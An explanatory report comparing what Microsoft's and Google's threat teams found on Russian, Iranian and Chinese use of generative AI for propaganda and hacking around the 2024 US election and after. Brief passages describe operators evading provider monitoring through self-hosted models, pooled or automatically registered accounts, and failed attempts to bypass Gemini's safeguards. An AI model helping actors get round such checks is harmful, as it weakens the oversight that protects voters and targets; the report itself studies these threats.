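# What Microsoft and Google threat teams reported on state actors' use of generative AI

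## Who wrote the reports and what each team could see

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. When these tools reached the public in late 2022, many people feared that governments would use them to flood foreign elections with propaganda. Much of the public evidence on what governments did with them comes from two corporate teams. The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) tracks state-backed influence operations. The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks state-backed hacking and cybercrime as well as influence operations.

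The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) examined propaganda already in circulation to judge whether it was made with the help of AI, while the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) read what state-linked users had typed into Gemini, Google's AI assistant.

### Terms

An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive attempt to sway an audience, such as a set of social media accounts whose Chinese operators pose as American voters. Google's analysts call this an "information operation." A hacking group is a government-backed team that breaks into computer networks. Security firms often call such a team, for example the Iranian group APT42, an advanced persistent threat, or APT. In *Securing US Elections from Nation-State Adversaries*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2024), told the US Senate how APT42 took over a political operative's personal account in June 2024. The hackers used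 that account to send a member of a presidential campaign's staff a phishing email, a message meant to trick its reader into giving up access.

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. Gemini is hosted, so Google receives each prompt (the request a user types), can keep a prompt log of requests and answers, and can close the account. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3, because its parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) are published. Self-hosting means running an open-weight model on machines the user controls. If a propagandist runs Llama 3 on an office server to translate articles, Meta receives none of the prompts and has no account to close.

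### The teams and their reports

Smith told the senators that MTAC had dozens of staff and that its mission was to detect, assess and disrupt "cyber influence threats" to Microsoft, its customers and democracies. GTIG combines Google's Threat Analysis Group with the intelligence arm of Mandiant, a security firm that investigates break-ins for its clients. Google therefore has some evidence from outside its own products.

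Microsoft labels a group it is still trying to understand with "Storm" and a number, and may later give it a permanent name. Storm-1516, for example, is a Russian group that makes staged videos. Google uses code names such as DRAGONBRIDGE for influence actors. One actor can therefore have several names. Microsoft first called DRAGONBRIDGE, a Chinese network, Storm-1376 and then Taizi Flood, while most outside researchers call it Spamouflage.

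MTAC published five reports on the US presidential election of November 2024. The first, Microsoft's *Protecting Election 2024 from foreign malign influence* (2023), is dated 8 November 2023. Smith and Hutson (2023) had announced it the day before in *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections*. The second, Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024), followed on 17 April 2024 and contains the team's first long assessment of AI in influence campaigns. The third, on Iran, came out on 8 or 9 August (Microsoft's own pages give both dates). The fourth, of 17 September, covered Russian efforts against the campaign of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz. The last was Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), of 23 October, which the company summarised the same day in *As the U.S. election nears, Russia, Iran and China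 step up influence* (2024).

These reports covered foreign interference in general. Even in April 2024, when MTAC wrote about AI at length, AI took up less than half of an eight-page report. The rest covered topics such as hacking, forged news sites and the return of a sanctioned Ukrainian politician.

GTIG published Google's first report in the series, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), in January 2025. The report was entirely about AI, and GTIG has updated it five times. The first update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), appeared on 5 November 2025. The second, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), appeared on 12 February 2026 and covered the last quarter of 2025. The other three came out on 11 May, 8 September and 16 November 2026.

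The updates draw on more than Gemini. GTIG also used Mandiant's investigations and its own research for the May 2026 issue, and it describes the September and November issues as covering non-Google tools too. The updates are mostly about hacking. Mitchell (2026) described the September issue as covering espionage groups, criminals and influence operators, but the article's headline, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, mentions only cyberattacks. The May issue is very long but has only a few paragraphs on influence operations.

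### How MTAC worked

MTAC's analysts start with something public, such as a video on X, a post on Telegram, or an article on a website that imitates a newspaper, and then try to work out who is behind it. Much of the evidence comes from how the item spreads. Microsoft reported in April 2024 that a Storm-1516 campaign usually starts when a supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist appears on a video channel set up for the purpose. A network of seemingly unconnected websites then covers the story, and days or weeks later Americans repeat it, probably without knowing where it began. If a new video spreads the same way through the same websites, the analysts have grounds to attribute it to Storm-1516.

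MTAC worked with other Microsoft teams, including the AI for Good Lab, on the separate question of whether AI helped make the item. It also kept a log of incidents sorted by type of manipulation. The lab had built detection models that estimate whether AI generated or altered media. Smith said the lab had trained them on about 200,000 examples of AI-made and real content. He mentioned models for images and video but none for text, so an AI-written article would have been harder for the team to recognise than a deepfake (synthetic or altered video, audio or imagery that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not).

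Determining that a file is synthetic also doesn't identify the product used to make it. Microsoft attaches a label of origin, called content credentials, to images from its own generators, and an analyst can identify the tool from the label if nobody has removed it. Images made with another company's generator, or the operator's own, don't carry Microsoft's label.

MTAC has a better view of reach, the number of people who saw or shared a piece of content. Platforms display view counts, and analysts can look for copies on other sites. View counts are a rough measure because one person can watch twice, and they don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

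This method can reveal more about a video's audience and probable source than about how it was made. In a video from October 2024, a man accused Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president, of sexual assault. Microsoft reported that it gained nearly 5 million views on X in under 24 hours, and MTAC attributed it to Storm-1516 with "moderate confidence". The video showed signs of manipulation, but researchers remained unsure of the type and extent, and MTAC could not name the tool used.

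Microsoft also runs hosted models, including its Copilot assistant, and could in principle have searched its own prompt logs for the same actors. MTAC's analysts don't describe such a search in the April or October report. Their evidence is limited partly because they chose to study what voters were being shown.

### How GTIG worked

GTIG starts with known groups. Its analysts track them using what Google calls "technical signals", which the company does not list, and match these signals with activity on Google's services. When a match leads to a Gemini user, GTIG can examine that user's prompts and Gemini's responses, including refusals. For the January 2025 report, analysts reviewed the prompts with help from a large language model, the kind of AI system that underlies Gemini. Google did not explain how analysts split the work with the model or how often the model misclassified prompts.

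The scope of that study was narrow in several ways:

- **Product.** It covered the Gemini web application, the version a person types into. Developers can also connect their own software to Gemini through a programming interface (API), which suits automated bulk production better. The January study did not extend to it, though by May 2026 GTIG was reporting on malware that called Gemini in this way.
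- **Period.** A Google spokesperson said that the research took place over the course of 2024, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. Google gave no start or end date.
- **Users.** Only groups that GTIG already tracked could appear. On the influence side there were fifteen of them: eight linked to Iran, four to Russia and three to China.
- **Question.** The analysts wanted to know how these groups used AI and whether any of it amounted to a new technique. They did not set out to measure what the output did to an audience.

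The third restriction matters most for generalising from the data. The data leaves out groups that GTIG has never identified, as well as known groups that reach Gemini through accounts with no visible link to their other work. Some users now try to avoid such links. In May 2026 Google described China-linked hacking groups using, or trying to use, tools that register accounts automatically or pool several accounts behind one relay. Pooling can hide an individual user's traffic pattern from the provider's monitoring.

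Prompt logs also don't show what a user does with the answer. If an operator asks for an article, GTIG can see which model wrote it and what instructions it received, but has to search elsewhere to learn whether anyone published it. In the same May 2026 update, GTIG wrote that it had not found the influence content made with Gemini "in the wild", meaning in circulation. The operators may have discarded the content or edited it beyond recognition, or GTIG may have missed it.

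GTIG also looks at the open web, where it has the same difficulty as MTAC. In videos from a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload, its analysts noticed voice-overs that closely resembled the voices of real journalists. They called this "suspected" voice cloning because they were judging by the sound and had no logs to check.

### One invented article, observed both ways

Suppose an operator in a group known to both companies drafts a false story that an American senator secretly owns a villa abroad. He pastes the draft into Gemini, asks for natural American English and five headlines, and picks one. He publishes the story on a website that poses as a small-town newspaper in Ohio. Twenty fake accounts on X post the link, and the posts get 40,000 views.

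GTIG would have the draft, the request, the five headlines and the time of each exchange under the group's name. It might also see an earlier request that Gemini refused. It would not learn from the log which headline he chose, what the website was called or whether anyone read the story.

MTAC would have the finished article, the website, the twenty accounts and the 40,000 views. It might recognise the group from earlier use of the same website. The English would be fluent, but unless the operator were careless, MTAC could not tell whether it came from the operator's model, any of a dozen others or a human translator. Google recounted one case of carelessness, in which some stories on the fake news sites of a pro-Russian actor called CopyCop still contained metadata showing that someone had prompted a language model to rewrite real news with a political slant.

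Small changes to the story alter what each team would find.

| What the operator does | MTAC's record | GTIG's record |
|---|---|---|
| Uses Gemini and publishes the article | Article, website, accounts and views, but probably no tool | Prompts, answers and group, but no proof of publication |
| Uses a self-hosted model and publishes the article | Article, website, accounts and views, but probably no tool | No prompts |
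| Uses Gemini and drops the article | Nothing | Prompts, answers and group |
| Uses Gemini through an account that GTIG has not tied to the group, and publishes | Article, website, accounts and views, but probably no tool | Prompts that sit in Google's logs without anyone connecting them to the group |

In the second case, the article looks the same to MTAC as in the first, but GTIG's logs contain no trace of it. A count of Gemini prompts is therefore weak evidence of how often operators use other tools. Google itself suggested in January 2025 that Russian hacking groups might have used Gemini so little because they ran models locally.

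### What the companies sell and what they disclose

Both companies sell AI products and security products, and both decide what the public learns from their investigations. Smith described Microsoft to the Senate as "heavily invested in AI". Google's threat reports include a link to book a demonstration of its paid intelligence service. On the day of the November 2026 update, Google also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes AI Threat Defense, a Gemini-based product.

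These interests can conflict, because a company that sells a chatbot benefits from news that its safeguards held and attackers gained little from it, while a company that sells protection benefits from news that attackers are getting better. Google also has a political interest. TechTarget noted that, alongside the January 2025 report, Google's president of global affairs called for policies to help American companies keep their lead in AI. These interests don't make the findings false, and researchers at two other security firms told TechTarget that Google's results matched what they had observed. However, their remarks concerned hacking more than propaganda, and their employers sell security too.

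Selective disclosure is harder to allow for. Anyone can check the view count of a video that MTAC has described, at least while it remains online, but outsiders cannot see Gemini's logs. In January 2025 Google published shares, numbers of groups and short descriptions of requests, without the full prompts or any total. Readers can learn that Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of the prompts from influence operators, but not whether those groups sent hundreds of prompts or hundreds of thousands.

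## What Microsoft found in circulation during the 2024 elections

### The April 2024 assessment

By April 2024, MTAC's analysts had found that Russia, Iran and China, the three states they were watching, had each used some form of generative AI in propaganda since the summer of 2023. The analysts had not seen the polished deepfake video that many people feared would fool a whole electorate. Microsoft reported that AI content from state actors had rarely reached many people on social media and had deceived an audience in only a few cases.

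Russian operators often use an older, simpler kind of forgery, in which they write a false news story and put a real media organisation's logo on it. These stories drew several times more views and shares than any fully or almost fully AI-generated video MTAC had assessed. That comparison leaves out real footage with a little AI added, which the analysts thought worked better than fully AI-generated video.

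Microsoft left open the possibility that AI could do harm. It wrote that any sophisticated deepfake that appeared in November would probably be made with a tool that was not then on the market.

### Five conditions that help AI content work

The analysts also named five conditions under which AI content had a better chance of spreading or deceiving people.

Microsoft expected AI-enhanced material to be more effective than wholly generated material. Fully synthetic videos of Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky were common by then, but they were unconvincing, and people often debunked them quickly because almost everything in them was false. Authentic video with a little AI-generated speech added contains fewer false details to notice, and it is cheaper and simpler to make.

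Fake audio had worked better than fake video. Recordings of a person's voice are often easier to obtain than suitable footage, cloning a voice takes less computing power, and audio has no visual flaws that might reveal a fake. MTAC's example came from Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023, which its report mistakenly calls presidential. Fake recordings imitated the politician Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová. MTAC called them "more convincing" but did not say who made them or how many people heard them.

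Fakes deceive people more easily in private settings, where a person who hears a recording in a phone call or receives it in a direct message has to judge it alone. On a public platform, somebody usually recognises the old footage behind a fake or spots an oddity, and tells everyone else. View counts come from public platforms, so MTAC's analysts had the least data on the private settings where they thought AI was most persuasive.

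People are easier to deceive when they are frightened, or when news is breaking and nobody yet knows the facts. During the August 2023 wildfires on Maui, Hawaii, the Chinese state actor Storm-1376 claimed that the US government had started the fires to test a "weather weapon". It posted the claim in at least 31 languages, with AI-generated pictures of burning coastal roads and houses. Microsoft gave no audience figures, so the case does not show that the pictures convinced anyone.

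Fakes of lesser-known people are harder to catch. American voters have seen so many videos of presidential candidates that they notice when one looks or sounds wrong, but few know how a local election worker looks or sounds. Microsoft's analysts had the same concern about fakes involving languages and regions unfamiliar to the audience.

MTAC inferred these conditions from incidents and did not test them separately. They also overlap. For instance, MTAC thought audio worked well largely because people often hear it in private, so its success may be due as much to the setting as to the medium.

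### China and the Taiwan election

Microsoft first saw a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election in Taiwan's presidential and legislative elections of 13 January 2024. *Same targets, new playbooks*, Microsoft's report on East Asia of 4 April 2024, gives the details.

Storm-1376 was the most prolific user of AI among the Chinese actors. Its operations spanned more than 175 websites and 58 languages. In December 2023 it promoted AI-generated memes about William Lai, the ruling party's presidential candidate, that counted down the days until his party would lose power. It also used AI-generated news anchors in campaigns about Taiwanese officials. Microsoft identified the tool used for the anchors as CapCut, a video editor from the Chinese company ByteDance. The group had used such anchors since at least February 2023, and their number had grown in the months before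 the report.

On election day the network posted audio in which Terry Gou, the owner of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, appeared to endorse a presidential candidate. Gou had left the race himself in November and had made no such statement. Microsoft judged the voice "likely AI generated". Taiwanese fact-checkers had already debunked a forged letter with the same endorsement that had circulated days earlier. YouTube acted on the audio before it reached a significant number of users.

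Few voters could hear the Gou audio because YouTube intervened, so it is weak evidence about what they would have believed. It does show that a platform can limit a recording's reach by acting within hours. Microsoft headed this part of the report "AI surges (but fails to sway)", but warned that China's experiments might prove effective later. Google, which calls Storm-1376 DRAGONBRIDGE, has also reported that few real users engaged with the network's content.

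Storm-1376 did little better in the United States. In late September 2024 it attacked Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and tagged celebrities and news outlets to attract attention, but Microsoft found virtually no authentic engagement. A smaller Chinese actor, Storm-1852, had more success with short videos mocking President Joe Biden, some of which gained hundreds of thousands of views. Its operators replied to comments, polled their followers and reposted other people's content. They released clips edited from news footage within four to five hours of the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Microsoft credited Storm-1852's results to its speed and its attention to an audience, and did not mention AI.

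### Russia and the Harris videos

Storm-1516 was the most effective Russian actor of the campaign, and its best-known story shows its method. In late August or early September 2024, the group released a video in which an actor claimed that Kamala Harris had left a girl paralysed in a hit-and-run accident in 2011. It published the story on a website that posed as a local San Francisco news outlet. The site was days old, according to Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024).

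Many social media accounts then spread the claim on X, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. The website, which had made the story look like local journalism, soon disappeared. Salon (2024) put the claim's views on X alone at 7 million. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network creates fake content to smear Harris campaign* reports that right-leaning users had joined in by then, and that their posts citing the story drew millions of views.

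In a video of 25 September, a man posing as a park ranger accused Harris of killing an endangered rhinoceros in Zambia. MTAC's analysts called the video "clearly scripted and unconvincing", but anyone who checked the claim would find what looked like several sources: a YouTube channel that existed only to host the video, a website that repeated the story and linked to YouTube, and a correspondent for the Russian state broadcaster RT who linked to the website.

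The clearest AI example appeared in mid-September, when Russian-language accounts on X and Telegram posted a video of Harris with AI-generated speech. In it, she seemed to say that Trump had refused to "even die with dignity". The video gained tens of thousands of views on X after an RT correspondent posted it on 23 September.

| Video | How the makers produced it | Views MTAC reported |
|---|---|---|
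| Harris supporters attack a man at a Trump rally (Storm-1516) | Staged | Millions |
| Harris hit-and-run (Storm-1516) | Staged, with an actor | Millions |
| Fake New York billboard about Harris (Storm-1679, another Russian group) | Not stated | More than 100,000 on X in four hours |
| Harris insults Trump (Russian actors, no group named) | AI-generated speech on video | Tens of thousands on X |
| Sexual assault claim against Tim Walz (Storm-1516, moderate confidence) | Signs of manipulation, type unsettled | Nearly 5 million on X in under 24 hours |

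Microsoft concluded in October that traditional techniques had "much more impact and reach" than AI content. The hit-and-run video reached perhaps a hundred times as many people as the AI-made Harris video, but this compares one of the year's biggest Russian successes with a single deepfake. Storm-1516 also had a network of websites and amplifiers ready, which may explain much of the gap.

Ari Ben Am, an adjunct fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, also stressed distribution. He said AI content was "no replacement for developed infrastructure" and that AI-generated networks had consistently struggled to gain traction with real users (FDD, 2024).

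The Harris deepfake met two of the five conditions, since its makers added AI to a video and relied on audio. But they imitated one of the most familiar people in the country and posted the result in public, where the analysts expected fakes to fail. The analysts would have predicted its small audience from those two weaknesses, though one video cannot show which mattered.

Whether the Walz video fits Microsoft's October conclusion depends on how it was made. If its makers used AI, one of the most viewed Russian videos of the autumn is a large exception to that conclusion, whereas ordinary editing would make it another success for the old methods. Microsoft was also not entirely consistent about which videos it labeled as AI. Its summary of the October report introduced the rhinoceros video as one of several "AI-enhanced deepfake videos" about Harris (Microsoft, 2024), but the full report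 describes a staged interview and does not mention AI in connection with it.

### Iran's news sites and the return to simpler methods

Iran's use of AI was less visible. Storm-2035 ran four websites that posed as American news outlets and targeted voters on opposing political sides. Nio Thinker wrote for liberals and called Trump a "raving mad litigiosaur", while Savannah Time claimed to be a trusted conservative source in Savannah, Georgia. Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) reports that the four sites belonged to a campaign that had run since at least 2020 and included more than a dozen sites in English, French, Spanish and Arabic.

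MTAC's analysts concluded from the pages' source code and clues in the articles that the operators were probably using AI tools to write headlines and keywords and to rephrase articles stolen from American publications. Rephrasing hides the theft and helps a page appear in search results. By August, the analysts had found no significant promotion of the sites on social media. Paganini (2024) reported in *OpenAI dismantled an Iranian influence operation targeting the U.S. presidential election* that OpenAI soon tied the operation to ChatGPT accounts and also saw no wide audience. In October, MTAC still counted about eight articles a week on each site.

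In the August report, MTAC also made its clearest statement that operators were losing interest in AI content. Microsoft wrote that nearly all the actors had tried to use AI in their operations, but that many had recently "pivoted back" to techniques that had worked before. These were simple digital manipulation, real material with a false description, and trusted logos on false information. Microsoft did not say how many actors had gone back or how it knew they had.

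The retreat was partial at most. In September, MTAC described Rybar, a Russian media operation it now called Volga Flood, as a leading user of AI to do more than its staff could alone. In October, it reported that Russian actors had been integrating generative AI into their election work over the previous month. The Storm-2035 case suggests that an operator can give up on deepfakes because people don't share them and still use a language model every day to rewrite articles.

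### How well the claim about reach holds up

MTAC never published its log of incidents, the number of items in it or how many views would count as "much reach". It also didn't give the figures behind "several times more views and shares". Outsiders cannot tell whether the analysts compared typical items or only the most successful ones.

Most propaganda fails, whether or not it was made with AI. Microsoft said in October that most of the Russian videos it had just described, including staged ones, had received minimal engagement. To show that AI content does worse, MTAC would need to compare average engagement for AI and non-AI content, preferably from the same actor using the same accounts, but its reports mostly describe striking individual cases.

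Detection also biases the count, because analysts can only count AI content they recognise, and clumsy fakes are easier to recognise than good ones. A convincing voice clone that nobody questioned would be missing from the log or logged as an ordinary recording. The problem is worse for text. MTAC caught Storm-2035 partly because of traces in the source code. An operator who left no such traces could have published AI-written articles that were never counted, so the finding of limited reach is much better supported for deepfake videos than for text.

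Views don't measure persuasion either. Some of the hit-and-run story's 7 million views must have come from people who were laughing at it. A fake recording that reached 500 voters in a small town could matter in a close local race.

The evidence therefore supports only a narrow conclusion. MTAC looked for a wholly synthetic video from Russia, Iran or China that fooled a mass audience, and did not find one before the US election. Such a video would have been hard to miss, since journalists and fact-checkers would also have noticed its success.

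Microsoft came closest to answering these doubts a year later, when it published a short description of its method. In its annual Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2025) said that it evaluates AI content from state adversaries by its potential stakes, its reach, and how long it persists across platforms and audiences. A chart shows average impact scores for China, Iran and Russia on a scale from 0 to 10, but readers can't use country averages to check how the analysts scored the Harris deepfake or any other item.

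### Microsoft's counts since the election

The same report shows a steep rise in the number of AI-made samples Microsoft attributed to state adversaries, charted by posting date from January 2023 to July 2025. July 2025 had more than 200 samples, which Zhou (2025), in *Microsoft: Sharp Increase in Ai-Aided Cyberattacks*, puts at over four times the figure for July 2024 and over ten times that for July 2023. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, described the increase over 2024 as more than double, so the size of the rise is less certain than its direction.

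Zhou's figures also give a rough idea of the sample size, which the election reports omit. Microsoft had identified roughly 50 samples from July 2024, four months before the US vote, and about 20 from July 2023. If the chart draws on the same log as the election reports, MTAC's judgment about reach in April 2024 rested on dozens of items a month. Part of the later growth may also reflect better detection or more analysts.

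Microsoft wrote that some operators had become "AI-first", meaning they put AI content and tools ahead of traditional methods. It said these actors were flooding the internet with synthetic media to numb audiences and exhaust detection systems, whereas earlier actors had tried to create a spectacle. If that is their aim, the view count of any single video is a poor measure of success, because a thousand videos with 500 views each add up to half a million views.

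Microsoft has not shown that reach grew along with volume. It wrote that AI had made influence operations "more effective" when combined with hacking techniques, but gave no audience figures with that claim. Its impact scores for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025 can be compared, but each score combines reach with stakes and persistence, so a country's average could rise while its audience stayed the same.

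The next Digital Defense Report covers July 2025 to June 2026. Cox (2026) introduced it on 1 October 2026 in *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report*. None of the ten main takeaways in Microsoft (2026) is about influence operations, but the company warns there that synthetic content makes people both easier to manipulate and less willing to trust legitimate sources. A false video could reduce that trust even if it convinced nobody, and view counts would not measure this effect.

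MTAC published five reports on the 2024 election but does not appear to have published a similar series on the US midterms of 3 November 2026. The Bloomberg story *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cites people familiar with US intelligence, who said that all three countries were active online before the vote and that Russia was the most aggressive. State actors had already used assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns elsewhere, but three weeks before election day it was still unclear whether they were doing the same for the midterms.

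## What Google found in the Gemini prompts of state-linked groups

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported on how state hacking groups had used OpenAI's models. OpenAI has since also covered influence operations, for example in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026). Google has covered both hacking groups and influence operations since its first report in January 2025.

### Hacking groups

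Google found that hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini, and those from Iran and China used it most. More than ten Iranian groups used it, and one of them, APT42, accounted for over 30% of their use. Google saw only three Russian groups, and most of their requests looked harmless.

The hackers mostly used Gemini for routine programming and research tasks, such as fixing code, explaining published security flaws, translating text and looking up organisations they might attack. North Korean users drafted cover letters and researched jobs, which Google thought would help the country place undercover IT workers in Western companies. Google concluded that Gemini made hackers more productive but saw no sign that they had developed novel capabilities with it. Some users tried to bypass Gemini's safeguards, but Google reported that they failed.

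### What influence operators asked for

The eight Iran-linked influence groups sent three quarters of the prompts that Google traced to influence operators. Three China-linked and four Russia-linked groups sent the remaining quarter. The table gives examples of the groups' requests.

| Task | Iran-linked groups | China-linked groups | Russia-linked groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | The Iran-Iraq war | Taiwanese politicians and their actions toward China | The war in Ukraine |
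| Translation | Farsi proverbs into other languages | Texts between Chinese and other languages | Business terms into Russian |
| Writing | A report critical of Bahrain | Articles on social movements in particular regions | A proposal for a social media agency |
| Headlines | A French headline to draw viewers in | No example given | Article titles rewritten to attract more attention |
| Personas | A logo | A company profile for a media company | No example given |
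| Campaign planning | Ways to increase engagement on social media | No example given | A content strategy for different platforms and regions |

The Iranian operators used Gemini to translate existing material, including news-like articles, and to explain particular phrases in it. They also wanted help making their English sound like a native speaker's and writing titles that search engines would rank highly. Some requests were obviously slanted. One operator wanted text that criticised a government minister, and another asked how a popular American television show perpetuates harmful stereotypes.

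Many of the translations were into Farsi. They included texts about the Iranian election and human rights, and news about the US economy in a tone the operator specified. Some of this output may have been meant for Farsi-speaking audiences, while some operators may simply have been reading the foreign press.

These requests match what Microsoft had inferred from the published pages of Storm-2035, the Iranian operation behind Nio Thinker and Savannah Time. However, Google did not name its eight groups, and OpenAI linked Storm-2035 to ChatGPT, so the match is better evidence of methods common to Iranian groups than of what Storm-2035 itself did.

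DRAGONBRIDGE, the Chinese network that Microsoft calls Storm-1376, carried out about three quarters of the China-linked activity. Most of that was general research. The network's operators asked about American and Taiwanese politics and the features of social media platforms. China-linked users also looked into foreign press coverage of China and the "five poisons", a Chinese government term for movements it regards as threats, such as Falun Gong and the campaign for Tibetan independence. One asked for a summary of the trailer for a film about a Chinese dissident.

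DRAGONBRIDGE used Gemini to write articles or other content in only a handful of cases, which is surprising because Microsoft found the network posting in 58 languages. Its staff may have written the posts themselves or used other software, as they did when they used CapCut to make news anchors.

Half of the Russia-linked activity came from KRYMSKYBRIDGE, an actor Google links to a Russian consulting firm that works with the government. About 40% came from actors associated with entities that the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin once controlled. Google also saw users from Doppelganger, a campaign known for copying the websites of Western newspapers.

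Several of the Russian requests resemble the paperwork of a communications agency. Besides the agency proposal and the content strategy, one operator wanted ideas for a public relations campaign with matching visual designs. This fits *The Bear Necessities*, in which two GTIG analysts later described outsourcing to contractors as a central feature of Russian influence activity (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026). They also noted that US sanctions named several contractors behind Doppelganger. Contractors have to win business and report to clients, so some of these prompts may have produced documents for a client in Moscow rather than for foreign voters. The Russian groups also researched AI tools they could run themselves.

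Almost all the requests Google listed would look ordinary if a student or a marketing firm had sent them. Google wrote that Gemini helped with common tasks such as creating content and summarising, but gave safety responses to more elaborate or openly malicious requests. Refusals therefore do little to stop influence operators, who mostly want ordinary writing and translation. To stop them, Google has to identify the users, and it reported disabling the accounts of those it identified.

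### Shares of prompts and the size of campaigns

Iran-linked groups sent three quarters of the influence prompts, but a country's share of Gemini prompts does not measure its share of the world's AI propaganda. Google calls the China-linked DRAGONBRIDGE the most prolific influence actor it tracks, yet DRAGONBRIDGE sent less than 19% of these prompts. It accounted for three quarters of the China-linked groups' activity, and those groups sent only part of the remaining quarter because Russia-linked groups sent some of it.

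The number of prompts is also a poor measure of work. Asking five times for a synonym takes five prompts, while pasting in a long article and asking for 50 headlines takes one. In Google's percentages, a question about the Iran-Iraq war counts as much as a request for a finished article.

The shares also don't follow audience size. Russia's Storm-1516 drew far larger audiences in 2024 than Iran's Storm-2035, yet Iran's share in Google's data is far larger than Russia's. The shares depend on which operators chose Gemini, how they divided their requests and how well GTIG could recognise them. They are more useful for comparing what each country's operators wanted, such as whether they mostly asked for research or for rewriting.

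### DRAGONBRIDGE's AI presenters

Because Google owns YouTube, it had better evidence of how audiences reacted to one network, DRAGONBRIDGE. It reported that the network had used a commercial AI service as early as 2022 to put artificial news presenters in its YouTube videos. The videos continued through 2024, and Google found that neither they nor the network's AI-generated images had significantly increased engagement from real viewers.

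This is closer to a fair test than most of Microsoft's examples, because a single actor posted material with and without AI. However, Google published no viewing figures and did not explain what it would have counted as significant. It also removed the channels as soon as it discovered them, so many of the videos had little time to attract viewers. Because so few real people watch the network, a more polished presenter may make no difference.

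### How the finding changed in the updates

In November 2025, Google reported that influence operators were still using Gemini for research, translation and writing. Some had also begun asking for help with software to automate parts of their work. Google had not found the articles they requested in circulation, and it had no evidence that the automation worked.

In its February 2026 update, Google again reported that it had not found the generated content in circulation and had seen no successful automation. It added Saudi Arabia to the countries it mentioned, saying that operators from there, as well as from China, Iran and Russia, were producing political satire and propaganda, some of it for physical media such as printed posters. Google did not explain how it knew about the posters if it had found none of the content in circulation. The operators may have mentioned in their prompts what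 the images were for.

GTIG's failure to find the content means less if prompts are hard to match with published items. GTIG can sometimes match hackers' prompts with their attacks. In the same update, it described a group that used Gemini to look for particular account credentials and email addresses and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts. An email address stays the same from the prompt to the attack, but an article's wording may change before publication, so the operators could have published a good deal of Gemini's writing without GTIG noticing.

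In all three updates from November 2025 to May 2026, Google reported in almost the same words that none of the attempts had created "breakthrough capabilities" for influence campaigns, but it never defined a breakthrough. The statement rules out dramatic gains, but it would be true whether AI had halved a campaign's costs or not helped it at all.

Google wrote in May 2026 that operators appeared more successful at building tools to support their work, though it gave no example of such a tool. It also noted that more of them were using AI-generated narration in material about contentious political topics.

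The main example in that update was Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that has long made videos carrying the branding of real media organisations. Its makers took part of a genuine vertical video of a journalist presenting a report. They followed it with a montage of other images and a voice-over that sounded like the same journalist delivering a false message. GTIG did not name the tool behind the suspected voice cloning.

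The videos meet several of the conditions that Microsoft's analysts named in April 2024, because they add synthetic sound to real footage and imitate someone less familiar than a president. The operators had adopted a promising technique, but Google published no view counts, so it is unclear whether it worked.

The summary at the top of the May report makes a much larger claim than the body, which is the better guide to what GTIG had observed. The summary says AI tools help fabricate "digital consensus" by "generating synthetic media and deepfake content at scale", and it gives Operation Overload as the example. The body describes suspected voice cloning in some videos and reports no breakthrough, and it gives no count of videos or accounts to support "at scale". The example also doesn't fit the claim very well, because a false consensus needs many voices that seem to agree, while Operation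 Overload borrowed the authority of individual journalists.

Sadowski and Wahlstrom, writing for GTIG seven weeks later, reported that pro-Russian actors were increasingly using generative AI for planning, research and content creation. AI is a small part of their article. It is one of five sample tactics, alongside older ones such as imitating news outlets and exploiting existing social divisions. The ten "key dynamics" they use to explain Russian influence activity cover matters such as persistence after exposure, the role of state media and the use of contractors, and none is about AI.

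The September 2026 update added more about Iran. Ynetnews reports in *Google: Iran expanding AI use in cyberattacks and influence operations* that Iranian operators had a language model write image-generator prompts specifying studio lighting, camera angle and skin texture, to produce lifelike portraits for fake online personas. They also told models to answer as energy-market analysts or psychological-warfare experts, and to build persuasion techniques into narratives that served Iran's aims. The only example of Iranian persona work in Google's January 2025 report was a logo.

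Press accounts differ on what the portraits were for. Mitchell also describes them as part of building false personas, but Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* calls them deepfakes for social engineering, or tricking people into giving up information or access. The same portrait could serve either purpose. A portrait of an invented analyst isn't strictly a deepfake, because it doesn't show a real person. It does replace the stolen profile pictures that operators used to rely on, which anyone could trace with an image search.

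Mitchell reports that in September Google still saw no major leap in influence operations, only better productivity in translation, content creation and persona building. Google also had not observed anyone successfully using interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign. Such a bot would run an account and reply to real people by itself, so one operator could argue with thousands of voters at once. Google's wording doesn't rule out failed attempts, or successful bots that GTIG mistook for people, which would be the hardest kind to spot.

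Productivity gains could still matter, because a campaign that can translate a story into ten languages in an afternoon can test more stories and keep the ones that spread. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. Google's updates contain evidence about how campaigns produce content, but almost none about whether that content changes people's minds.

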